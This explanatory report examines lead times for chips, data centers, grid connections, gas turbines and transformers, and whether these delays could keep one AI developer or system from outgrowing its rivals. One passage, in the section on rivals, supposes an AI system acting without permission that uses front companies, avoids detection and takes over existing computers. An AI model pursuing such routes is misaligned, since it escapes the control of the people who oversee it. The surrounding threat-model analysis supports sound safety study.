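# Power, data-center and chip-fab lead times as limits on how fast one AI could outgrow its rivals

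## What does it take to add AI compute, and what is a lead time?

AI compute is the computing capacity available to train and run AI models. Analysts measure it in chips, operations per second or the electrical power the chips draw. A developer with more compute can train larger models, run more copies of them and test more ideas, so companies and governments compete for it. Adding compute takes chips, buildings and electricity, and some of these take years to obtain. Do these delays stop any AI system or developer from growing far faster than its rivals?

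Lead times matter to AI safety because one long-standing worry is that a single AI, or whoever controls it, might pull so far ahead that nobody could check it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Construction times would matter less to a rival that gained this lead through better software or by taking over existing computers, but a rival that needed new facilities would have to wait for them to be built.

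### One chip, from fab to power supply

An AI accelerator is a specialized processor that does most of the computation in training and running a model. Nvidia, the leading designer, calls its version a GPU (graphics processing unit). Large US companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design most of these chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), while mostly Asian firms manufacture them. They do this in fabs, factories that build circuits on silicon discs called wafers. The fab for the most advanced chips usually belongs to the Taiwanese company TSMC. One 12-inch wafer yields dozens of accelerator dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the computing.

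A die needs high-bandwidth memory beside it: stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make this memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging then joins die and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, and here TSMC dominates again, with a process called CoWoS, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI hardware.)

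Epoch AI assumes these later steps take about ten weeks, from when the finished wafer leaves the fab to when the accelerator is sold. Testing and cutting the wafer take one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and more testing take roughly another eight. These figures exclude the time the wafer spends inside the fab.

The accelerator next goes into a server, and the servers go into a rack. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid has to flow through metal plates mounted on the chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes. A company with spare room in an older server hall therefore can't install these racks without first adding liquid cooling. Even when a suitable building is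 ready, chips take time to start work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows six weeks to six months between Nvidia booking a sale and the chips going live.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, needs about two years of construction, a few thousand workers and $32 billion for construction and computing equipment. The plan is for on-site gas turbines to supply the first power and for the site to connect to the Texas grid later, as it grows. Such sites usually also have backup diesel generators in case the main supply fails.

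At several steps in this supply chain, buyers have almost no alternative suppliers. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, Taiwan makes 92 percent of leading-edge logic chips, and one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators. The main bottleneck also changes over time. Epoch AI found that packaging limited chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the bottleneck. The memory shortage is expected to last through 2027.

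### The gigawatt as a unit

Because electricity is so hard to get in bulk, the industry now describes data centers by the power they need. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). San Diego draws about 0.8 GW on average. As of November 2026, the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the one Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW. Individual figures are rough, with about 80 percent of Epoch AI's estimates falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

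A data center's power capacity in gigawatts may refer to IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or to total facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. To get from GPU power to total facility power, Epoch AI multiplies by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for network switches and other equipment between servers, and by 1.4 for cooling and losses. By this estimate, a site needs about 2.44 watts for every watt its GPUs draw.

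A gigawatt of IT power can run roughly 450,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, a recent model. Epoch AI puts server power at 1,944 watts per GPU, and adding the 14 percent for other computing equipment brings that to about 2,216 watts. The newest generation, Vera Rubin, uses more power per GPU. According to *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026), a Japanese consortium called Noetra plans to run 27,500 Rubin GPUs on 140 MW, which works out to about 196,000 per gigawatt. The manufacturer Foxconn expects up to 3,557 racks per gigawatt, at a cost of up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At 72 GPUs a rack, that is up to about 256,000 GPUs.

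| Nvidia chip | GPUs per gigawatt | What the gigawatt probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 688,000 | Computing equipment |
| GB200 | 478,000 | Computing equipment |
| GB300 | 451,000 | Computing equipment |
| Vera Rubin | 196,000 to 256,000 | The whole site |

A gigawatt powers fewer new chips than old ones, but it provides more compute because each new chip does more. Epoch AI rates one GB200 as equal to 2.53 H100s, the older chip that analysts use as a yardstick. A gigawatt can power 688,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1.2 million H100s. So a developer that has run out of power can still add compute by replacing old chips with new ones, and a comparison of two rivals in gigawatts leaves out how modern their chips are.

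### Lead time and throughput

A lead time is the time from ordering something, or deciding to build it, to having it working. Throughput is the amount delivered per year. Much of the confusion about whether hardware "limits" AI comes from treating the two as the same.

A chip spends about eight weeks in packaging, assembly and testing, but packaging capacity can grow without shortening that time. Industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, with 90,000 to 110,000 expected by the end of 2026. That would be about a sevenfold increase in three years.

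A long lead time can also coexist with very fast growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says a new fab typically takes three to five years to build, but still expects AI companies to sustain the growth of their compute in the near term. Nvidia's data-center revenue reached $107.6 billion in a single quarter of 2026, up 110 percent in a year, though revenue is an imperfect measure of chip volume because prices change. Nobody planned and built a new fab within that year. Growth can come instead from fabs planned years earlier and from existing fabs switching to new customers. The four big US designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so, as Epoch AI points out, they could expand by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs.

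A long lead time limits how quickly a company can change its plans. Much of the compute that will come online over the next two years is in the committed pipeline, meaning that companies have already ordered it or begun to build it, and it will arrive whatever anyone decides today. Nvidia's supply commitments were $390 billion in November 2026, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Epoch AI, which lists only projects where construction has started, expects New Carlisle to reach 1,925 MW in 2028 and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW the same year. A rival that decides tomorrow to outbuild everyone would start a year or more behind these sites, and its orders would be filled after those already placed.

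### The critical path

When the parts of a project proceed in parallel, the project's lead time is that of its slowest part. Suppose a new site needs chips that take 12 months to arrive, a building that takes 18 months and a grid connection that takes 48. If the developer orders all three on the same day, the site opens after 48 months. It would take 78 months, the sum of the three, only if each step had to wait for the one before.

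A project's critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets its shortest possible duration. In this example it consists of the grid connection alone. Halving the construction time to nine months or paying extra for early chips would not bring the opening forward, and the chips would lose value in a warehouse. Cutting the grid connection time to 24 months would bring the opening forward by two years. Cutting the connection time to 12 months would gain only another six months, because construction would then take longest.

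In real projects, some steps depend on others. If installing and testing the chips takes three months and can begin only once the building has power, the site opens after 51 months. A cautious developer that won't pay for a building until the grid operator has approved and finished the connection does those two steps one after the other instead of in parallel, and the 48 months become 66. The shortest schedule requires committing billions of dollars before anyone knows for certain when the power will come, which is easier for some rivals than for others.

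It also means that a long lead time doesn't delay a project if there is a way around it. At Abilene, on-site gas turbines let the site begin work without its full grid connection. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, which would be impossible if each first had to wait four years for the grid. But buyers also have to wait for gas turbines.

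### Why waits grow when demand jumps

The length of such a queue follows from simple arithmetic. For a maker with a steady output,

waiting time ≈ backlog ÷ yearly output

where the backlog is everything customers have ordered and not yet received. A turbine maker with 80 GW of orders that ships 20 GW a year has a four-year wait for the next customer. (Queueing theory has a more general version, Little's law.)

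Suppose the same maker starts with a backlog of 40 GW, which is a two-year wait at its output of 20 GW a year. If orders then double from 20 GW a year to 40 and output stays the same, the backlog grows by 20 GW a year. After two years it reaches 80 GW and the wait has doubled to four years, even though each turbine takes no longer to build. In general, the number of years added to the wait each year is the ratio of new orders to output, minus one, which in this example is one year.

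Something similar has happened at GE Vernova, a large US maker of gas turbines. Its backlog, including reservations for future production slots, was 62 GW in the GE Vernova results for the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was 122 GW, and the company expected at least 130 GW by the end of 2026 (GE Vernova, 2026). Unless output also doubled over that year, new customers had to wait longer. In July 2026 the company's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said it was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

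The formula is only a first approximation. A backlog can overstate real demand, because reservations are less binding than firm orders and nervous customers may book places with several makers, then cancel all but one. Makers can also expand. If the firm with 80 GW of orders raised its output to 40 GW a year, the wait would fall to two years, though a new production line has a lead time too. The formula also gives the wait only for whoever joins the queue last. A company that reserved its turbines in 2024 doesn't face the 2026 wait, so two rivals' lead times for the same machine from the same factory can differ by years.

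### Who the rivals are

Companies are the most familiar rivals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* covers five of the leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. They can raise enormous sums and sign contracts years ahead, but they wait in the same queues as everyone else. However, they can rent compute instead of owning it, and cloud companies own nearly all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Renting helped OpenAI grow from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its capacity roughly tripled each year, although a large site takes about two years to build. A single company can grow much faster than construction times suggest if others have already built the capacity and will lease it.

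A state has other ways to shorten lead times. It can change the permitting rules that delay power lines, fund projects that private investors would not, or put its own orders ahead of private ones. It can also make other countries wait longer. China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory until new US export controls effectively closed that market to suppliers, according to Epoch AI. But a state cannot create a large electricity system by decree. Epoch AI estimates that 30 GW of AI data centers would take about 5 percent of US generation and 2.5 percent of China's, but 25 percent of Japan's, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. Japan's state-backed Noetra project, at 140 MW, is about a seventh the size of New Carlisle.

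An AI system might also compete on its own behalf. If it has its developer's permission, it is in effect part of the company and faces the same lead times. A system acting without permission could not openly sign a contract for power or turbines, so it would need people or front companies to do so, and each month of construction would give somebody a chance to notice. Large data centers are hard to hide because, as Epoch AI notes, their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images and thousands of workers from several organizations may pass through a site. Unless it had powerful human allies, such a system would have more reason to go after computers that are already running than to build new ones. Lead times might then limit it more than any company, or hardly at all, depending on how much existing capacity it could get.

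## How long does a connection to the power grid take?

The 48-month grid connection in the earlier example was an invented number. Real waits depend on who wants to connect and where. Power plants that want to supply the grid wait in one queue, and large users that want to draw from it, now mostly data centers, wait in another. Public discussion often confuses the two. The often-quoted "five-year wait" is for power plants, and a data center's wait may be shorter or longer. The power-plant queue still matters to data centers, because a grid with too few plants can't take on large new users.

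### Power plants that want to supply the grid

A power plant developer first files an interconnection request with the utility or regional grid operator that runs the local transmission lines. Engineers then study which lines and other equipment the new plant would overload, what upgrades the grid would need and how much of the cost the developer should pay. If the developer accepts, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement, and construction can follow. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), an annual survey from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes these steps and finds that most projects drop out along the way.

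Projects that drop out of the queue slow down the others. To study one plant, engineers have to assume which other plants will be connected. When a project withdraws late, the grid operator may have to redo the studies for those behind it, and the remaining projects may have to pay more for grid upgrades. Some of them may then withdraw too.

Generation and storage projects totaling 2,061 GW were waiting to connect at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the July 2026 edition of the survey. That is about one and a half times the capacity of all existing US power plants, but down from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW two years earlier. Developers will never build most of it. Of the capacity that entered the queues between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent. Even among projects that have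 signed a connection agreement, more than 40 percent withdraw. In 2025, the median time from request to agreement was well over three years, and from request to operation it was more than five.

The waits may have started to shorten. Plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that opened in 2025, according to *Queues Are Healing* (2026) by Interconnection.fyi, the company that compiles the data with Berkeley Lab. Half a year of completions is thin evidence, but developers of failing projects are also giving up sooner, after a median of 21 months instead of 35. The median wait is still far longer than the 22 months recorded in 2008.

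Berkeley Lab's median covers only plants that began commercial operation in a given year, and measures the time since each one entered the queue. It excludes plants that are still waiting, even after eight years, and those whose developers gave up. The median also reflects past conditions, since a plant that opened in 2025 after a five-year wait applied in 2020, before federal regulators overhauled the process.

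The 55-month median in the survey's 2025 edition covers only 72 percent of finished plants and none from the grid operators for New England and much of the Midwest. Texas plants made up 55 percent of that sample. Texas is faster than most regions, so a typical plant elsewhere probably waited longer than 55 months. The survey also leaves out plants that don't connect to the transmission grid, such as gas turbines that serve only the data center beside them.

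Much of the wait comes after the studies end. Plants that opened in 2024 took a median of 35 months to get from a signed agreement to operation, up from 11 months for those that opened in 2007, among the plants for which Rand and colleagues had both dates. During this stage, developers look for buyers for their electricity, apply for permits, and wait for equipment and new transmission lines. Faster studies would do little to shorten this stage.

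Grid-connection studies go faster in Texas, where requests since 2010 have taken an average of about 23 months to reach an agreement, compared with about 35 months for similar requests elsewhere. Most regions make a new plant wait until the grid has room for its output. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT (the Electric Reliability Council of Texas), lets a plant connect without network upgrades and orders it to produce less when the lines are full. Part of the wait elsewhere therefore comes from a policy that those regions could change.

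The worst delays have been at PJM, the largest US grid operator, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic region, including the huge cluster of data centers in northern Virginia. In 2022 PJM stopped reviewing new requests to connect power plants until 2026. Developers who had applied in 2022 and 2023 then had to reapply by April 27, 2026, so some had to start over after three years. PJM removed 353 projects, totaling 43 GW, that did not reapply. In June 2026 federal regulators approved an express track at PJM for a limited number of plants that can add a lot of capacity quickly, according to the Troutman Energy Report. Those plants will still need turbines and transformers, which also have long waits.

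### Data centers that want to draw from the grid

A data center goes through similar steps. The developer applies, and engineers study the effect on the grid. The developer pays a share of the upgrade costs and posts financial security, which it can lose if it backs out. The utility then builds the substation and lines, and the grid operator gives final permission to switch on (energization).

In Texas, large users' requests to connect to the grid run by ERCOT grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Another 198 requests arrived in the first quarter of 2026, according to Billo's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026) to ERCOT's board. By August the total was about 474 GW, 90 percent of it for data centers, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data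 Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*.

These requests amount to more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, 85.5 GW. Very little of this demand exists yet. As of March 2026, ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW of large users to switch on and had observed 3.9 GW in operation, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, which compiles ERCOT's slide decks.

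The gap exists partly because most of the requests are recent, and partly because many are duplicates or for projects unlikely to be built. As with turbine reservations, a company that needs one site may apply for several and keep whichever is approved first. Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* describes such "phantom" requests from the big cloud companies. Other projects have land and a request on file but lack financing or a customer, as Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* points out. Even ERCOT rejects the forecast it built from these requests. If that forecast were right, Texas would have to more than quadruple its electricity production in six years, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026).

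Speculative requests also lengthen the wait for serious ones. ERCOT used to study large users one at a time, and each new project could invalidate the studies of projects further along. ERCOT then had to repeat those studies, which cost money and took months. In June 2026 Texas adopted a method that ERCOT (2026) describes as the first of its kind at a US grid operator. ERCOT now studies all eligible projects of 75 MW or more in batches and divides the capacity that the grid can safely provide among them.

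| Date | Step in the first batch, "Batch Zero" |
|---|---|
| July 10, 2026 | Deadline for developers to submit studies and technical data |
| August 2026 | ERCOT sorts the projects into categories |
| April 2027 | ERCOT tells each project how many megawatts it can have in each year from 2028 to 2032 |
| June 2027 | Developers post financial security and prove that they control their sites |
| Summer 2027 | Applications open for the next batch |
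| Fall 2027 | ERCOT publishes the final plan for new transmission |

*ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) gives a preliminary count of about 205 GW of requests that qualified for Batch Zero. Another 274 GW did not qualify because they had no suitable earlier study, and 20 GW because the developers never sent a technical model of how their site would behave on the grid. The batch rules removed more than half of the requested capacity, but 205 GW is still more than twice the Texas record for peak demand, so ERCOT will probably have to give many projects less than they want or make them wait.

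Earlier applicants have a large advantage. A project that had completed its studies under the old system can enter as "base load" and keep the capacity those studies gave it. Later projects compete for the remaining capacity. A developer that decides in December 2026 to build a large site in Texas can't enter Batch Zero. If the next batch also takes nine months from deadline to results, that developer will learn in 2028 how much power it can have. Utilities may then need to build new lines before the site can use all of it.

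### Connecting sooner by using less at peak hours

A grid has to meet demand in the busiest hour of the year, so in most other hours some of its lines and power plants have spare capacity. A data center with a flexible connection uses that capacity. It gets power sooner in exchange for agreeing to cut its use when the grid is short of capacity.

Under the Texas batch process, a data center can start drawing some power from the grid before utilities finish building new transmission if it lets ERCOT automatically reduce its power whenever nearby lines are overloaded. Alternatively, it can have its own generation and limit how much it draws from the grid. This reduces the transmission capacity it needs, so a larger site can connect.

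A developer in a hurry can gain a lot of computing time by accepting occasional power cuts in exchange for an earlier connection. A site that shuts down completely for 100 hours a year loses about 1.1 percent of its computing time, while waiting one more year for a full connection loses 8,760 hours, more than 87 years of such cuts. Batteries or backup generators could cover some of those hours, and a company with several data centers could move part of the work elsewhere.

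The trade gets worse as more data centers make it. Suppose a region can supply 100 GW, and its existing demand is above 90 GW for 100 hours a year and above 80 GW for 1,000 hours. If 10 GW of flexible data centers connect, they need to cut back for at most 100 hours a year. If another 10 GW then connects, the data centers as a group need to cut back for up to 1,000 hours. The first developers to accept flexible terms get most of the benefit, unless the operator spreads later cuts across everyone.

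A developer also can't be sure how many hours it will lose, because that depends on the weather and on who else connects nearby. A region may have power to spare while the line to a particular site is full. A flexible site still needs its own substation and line, so agreeing to cuts doesn't remove all of the construction time.

Grid operators need to know that data centers will cut their power use when asked. In July 2026, Texas regulators approved a data center beside a wind farm on the condition that it cut its use rapidly in grid emergencies. They also limited its participation in programs that pay users to reduce demand. Wilden (2026) suggests in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that the order could become a template for similar sites.

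### What the new rules change

Federal rules and Texas rules are separate. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission, but its connection rules don't apply to ERCOT.

In October 2025 US Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider rules for connecting large users. That December FERC took its first big step, telling PJM to write clear rules for data centers that sit beside a power plant and limit what they draw from the grid (FERC 2026). These sites appeal to developers because the electricity doesn't have to cross crowded transmission lines. But an existing plant can't divert its output from the grid to a data center until all the upgrades needed for reliability are in service, and the plant's owner has to pay for them, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

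On June 18, 2026, FERC issued "show cause" orders requiring all six regional grid operators under its authority to either defend their existing rules for users of 20 MW or more or propose better ones. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) explains that FERC gave detailed guidance but did not impose a single national set of terms. Hissom, a utility accountant, says large users will pay more of the cost of the upgrades they cause under the orders, and expects waits to shrink. Whether they do will depend on the rules each operator writes and how fast it carries them out. Clearer rules can speed up studies and agreements, but utilities will still have to build the lines.

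The main Texas law is Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025. It gives regulators a say when a large user locates beside an existing power plant, so that ERCOT can still call on the plant in an emergency. Plants that came online after September 1, 2025 are exempt, which favors developers that provide their own new generation.

In September 2026 Texas's utility commission adopted connection standards weaker than its March proposal, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). The commission dropped a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, which would have cost a 1 GW site $50 million, and set a flat charge of $100,000 to begin a study. *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that a project can also fall up to 24 months behind schedule before its utility must report the unused capacity to ERCOT. Both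 changes make it easier to hold a place in the queue without building anything.

Batch Zero's entry requirements, however, are harder for a speculator to meet than a $100,000 fee. Developers have to disclose similar requests they have made and, depending on the type of project, may also have to confirm that they have ordered equipment with long delivery times and signed a building contract.

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott added an unplanned delay by ordering an audit of every data center in the Texas connection process. ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped giving data centers of 75 MW or more permission to switch on, though smaller sites could still connect. According to ERCOT (2026), 17 large data center and cryptocurrency projects had by then completed every ERCOT step except getting this permission, or were due to do so by the end of the year. Their combined demand is expected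 to reach 6.6 GW within five years. ERCOT scheduled its audit report for December 10 and a discussion with the commission for December 17, so a site that was ready in August faced a wait of more than four months.

A company with sites in several regions can send its chips elsewhere during a halt like this, while a company that depends on a single Texas site has to wait. This gives large developers another reason to apply in several places at once, which makes the queues longer for everyone.

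## How long do power plants and transformers take to obtain?

A grid connection is useful only with a power plant to supply the electricity and large transformers to change the voltage at both ends of the line. Buyers now wait years for much of this equipment. Many US data center developers want natural gas plants, which run day and night, so their longest wait is often for gas turbines.

### Large gas turbines

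A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and uses the hot gas to spin a generator. The largest produce several hundred megawatts. GE Vernova, Germany's Siemens Energy and Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the large ones. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports growing backlogs at all three companies.

| Maker | Backlog in 2026 | Yearly output | Backlog ÷ output | Reported wait |
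|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW | 20 GW (target for late 2026) | 6.1 years | Delivery in 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15 to 16 GW | 4.3 to 4.6 years | About 3 years |
| Mitsubishi | 32 or 35 GW (Jaffe gives both) | Doubling from its 2024 level | Unknown | Unknown |

The backlog formula gives a delivery date of late 2032 for the next GE Vernova customer's turbine, about a year later than the company's own date. Planned growth explains the difference. GE Vernova (2026) expects to make 24 GW in 2028 and is preparing for 30 GW in 2030. If output rises to 27 GW in 2029 and stays at 30 GW from 2030, the factories will finish today's backlog in mid-2031, compared with early 2032 if output stays at 24 GW. The delivery dates therefore depend partly on an expansion that hasn't happened yet.

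Even GE Vernova's target of 20 GW a year is recent. In the second quarter of 2026 the company shipped 3 GW, an annual rate of 12 GW, and signed orders and reservations for 20 GW (GE Vernova, 2026). Shipments vary a lot from quarter to quarter, so it may still meet its target.

For Siemens Energy, the formula gives a longer wait than the reported three years. But the company shipped 6 GW in one quarter, according to Jaffe, and at that pace 69 GW would last 2.9 years. It also makes many medium-sized turbines, which may have a shorter wait than the largest models. A developer willing to change supplier or turbine size could therefore get turbines a couple of years sooner.

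The wait for turbines has grown quickly. In December 2025, GE Vernova still had about 10 GW of turbines to sell for delivery in 2029 (GE Vernova, 2025). By July 2026, it had sold more than half of its 2031 output, so waiting those seven months to order delayed delivery by about two years.

At the end of 2025, GE Vernova had 40 GW of turbines on firm order and another 43 GW in slot reservations. Customers often pay 20 to 25 percent of the turbine's price to reserve a slot, sometimes before they have hired a construction firm or found a fuel supply (GE Vernova, 2026). Some of those projects will probably fail, which may free up their slots. But a deposit that large is much better evidence of real demand than a cheap request in the Texas grid queue.

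Data centers also get turbines that other customers would have bought. Siemens Energy head Christian Bruch said that so much capacity had gone to US data centers that many other buyers had postponed decisions. Data center operators make up only about a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). However, some utilities in the queue are also buying turbines to serve data centers.

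ServerNews also reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50 percent higher than in 2025. An AI developer can afford the increase more easily than most utilities can. Recent US estimates put a complete gas plant at roughly $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt, or up to $2.5 billion per gigawatt. The upper figure is about 5 percent of what Foxconn estimates a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest racks would cost.

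A turbine that arrives in 2031 may not produce power until 2032 or later. Crews can prepare the site before it arrives, but they then have to install, connect and test it. GE Vernova's Strazik told investors in 2025 that arranging permits, construction firms and fuel supply would also take time.

### Faster and slower sources of power

Onshore wind turbines are much quicker to get. In November 2026 GE Vernova announced two small German orders, one for turbines due to start operating in December 2027 and the other for turbines due to start in early 2028. That is 13 to 16 months from announcement to operation, not counting the earlier work of getting permission and land. One of the two customers mentioned "unexpected delays" before the order.

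Solar farms and batteries take about as long. John Ketchum, who runs NextEra Energy, the largest US builder of renewable power, said in 2025 that the company could build a battery site in 15 months and a solar farm in 18. NextEra has an interest in quoting short times, and his figures also leave out the wait for a grid connection.

Running a 1 GW data center around the clock on solar power would take at least 4 GW of panels, because even in a sunny part of the US, a solar farm's average output is only about a quarter of its rated capacity. The panels would cover 30 to 45 square miles, and the data center would also need batteries for the night and some other source for long cloudy spells. A developer can build all this in stages, but few places near existing data centers have that much free land.

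Owners of closed nuclear reactors expect a restart to take about three years. In September 2024 Constellation Energy announced that it would reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania by 2028 to supply Microsoft, and it later moved the target up to 2027. In October 2025 NextEra and Google announced a similar plan for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, with a target of early 2029. Very few closed US reactors are still intact enough to restart. Three Mile Island, Duane Arnold and the Palisades plant in Michigan total about 2.2 GW, roughly the power planned for Microsoft's Fairwater site alone.

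New reactors are the slowest option. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a license in 2008 to add two reactors. Construction of the first began in March 2013, and it entered commercial service in July 2023, about seven years late. Smaller reactors with more factory-made parts might be faster to build. In May 2025, Ontario approved construction of a 300 MW model designed by GE Vernova and Hitachi, and planned to connect it to the grid by the end of 2030. In the US, GE Vernova was still choosing sites for small reactors in December 2025.

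| Source | Order or decision to operation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 13 to 16 months | German orders, November 2026 |
| Solar with batteries | About 18 months | NextEra, 2025 |
| Restarted reactor | About 3 years | Owners' plans, 2024 and 2025 |
| Large gas turbine | 3 to 5 years for delivery, then installation | Siemens Energy and GE Vernova, mid-2026 |
| New reactor | 5.5 years planned, 10 years achieved | Ontario, 2025; Vogtle, 2013 to 2023 |

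A gas project that already has its turbines can finish before a solar farm ordered today. A developer starting now would finish solar with batteries years before a new large gas plant, but the solar would need far more land.

### Large power transformers

Transformers raise or lower the voltage of alternating current. Power plants use large power transformers, which can weigh hundreds of tons, to raise the voltage for long-distance transmission, and substations use them to lower it again. Distribution transformers, such as the gray cans on utility poles and the cabinets beside server halls, then bring the voltage down to what buildings can use. Factories make distribution transformers in large numbers to fairly standard designs. The shortage of large power transformers is much worse than that of distribution transformers, although news reports often describe a single "transformer shortage"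 covering both.

Manufacturers design most large power transformers for one site. The voltages, physical size and behavior during a fault all have to suit the grid around it, so a transformer built for one substation often won't work at another. The design takes weeks or months before manufacturing begins.

A transformer's core is a stack of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, an alloy whose crystals line up so that it wastes little energy as the magnetic field reverses. Few mills make it, and the US has just one producer, Cleveland-Cliffs. Coils of paper-wrapped copper wire surround the core. Workers wind them largely by hand, a skill that takes years to learn, because a small flaw in the insulation can destroy the transformer. The factory then dries the paper for days in a vacuum oven, fills the tank with oil and tests the transformer with surges that imitate lightning. If it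 fails a test, workers may have to take it apart and rebuild it.

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in August 2025 that US buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer, and 144 weeks for one that connects a power plant to the grid. Prices for large power transformers had risen 77 percent since 2019. The firm expected supply in 2025 to fall short of demand by 30 percent for large power transformers and 10 percent for distribution transformers.

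Most of the 128 weeks is probably spent waiting for factory capacity. In 2021 the average wait for a transformer was about 50 weeks, according to a 2024 report by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president. Transformers haven't changed much since then. If it takes about 50 weeks to design one, get the materials and build it, a shortage of factory capacity accounts for the other 78.

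Waiting for parts can also delay a transformer. One such part is the bushing, an insulated terminal that carries current through the wall of the transformer's metal tank. GE Vernova, which agreed in October 2026 to buy the leading bushing maker Trench Group, says Trench has about $5 billion in orders and long-term supply agreements, some reaching into the 2030s. That is roughly four years of sales for Trench, whose yearly revenue is a little over €1 billion.

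Transformers don't always delay a project. A developer waiting five years for a gas turbine can order the transformer halfway through that wait and lose no time. But a solar farm that takes 18 months to build would then stand idle for more than a year if its developer ordered a transformer on the first day and it took 144 weeks to arrive. NextEra's short construction times are therefore plausible only if it bought its transformers in advance. Large developers can afford to stock transformers, which gives them another advantage over newcomers.

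Solid-state transformers, which change voltage with electronic switches, may eventually reduce the number of conventional transformers some data centers need. ServerNews reports that a large cloud company has ordered a 6 MW unit from GE Vernova. A 1 GW site would need almost 170 units of that size, and it would still need large power transformers to connect to high-voltage lines.

### Why manufacturers expand slowly

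Turbine makers remember how earlier booms ended. US power companies ordered huge numbers of gas turbines around 2000, then canceled many of them when electricity prices fell and the energy trader Enron collapsed. Demand slumped again in the 2010s. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world's factories could make about 400 large turbines a year, while customers wanted about 110. Siemens announced 6,900 job cuts, mostly in its power businesses, and General Electric, which then owned GE Vernova's business, announced 12,000. A year later General Electric wrote off about $22 billion of the value of its power division. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) notes that the industry spent much of the past decade managing this overcapacity.

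GE Vernova has therefore added output mostly inside its existing factories. In December 2025 Strazik described how the company would raise output from 20 GW a year to 24. About 2 GW would come from spare capacity in Belfort, France, which makes an older, less efficient 90 MW model and needed no new capital spending. The other 2 GW would come from Greenville, South Carolina, where the company was installing about 400 new machines over two years and had signed a labor contract that allowed normal weekend shifts. This suggests that a manufacturer that wants to can raise output by a fifth within two or three years without building a new factory.

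The company is less certain about going further. Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, said the increase to 30 GW would depend on firm future orders, according to Jaffe. Mitsubishi's finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, said that doubling capacity did not mean the company would immediately try to book twice as many orders.

GE Vernova and Siemens Energy could pay for more factories, so a lack of money isn't what holds them back. In late 2025 GE Vernova planned to spend $10 billion on factories, equipment and research over the four years to 2028. In October 2026 it doubled its share buyback authorization to $20 billion. Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy more than doubled its profit margin to 12.4 percent in its 2026 financial year and announced up to €9 billion in additional buybacks.

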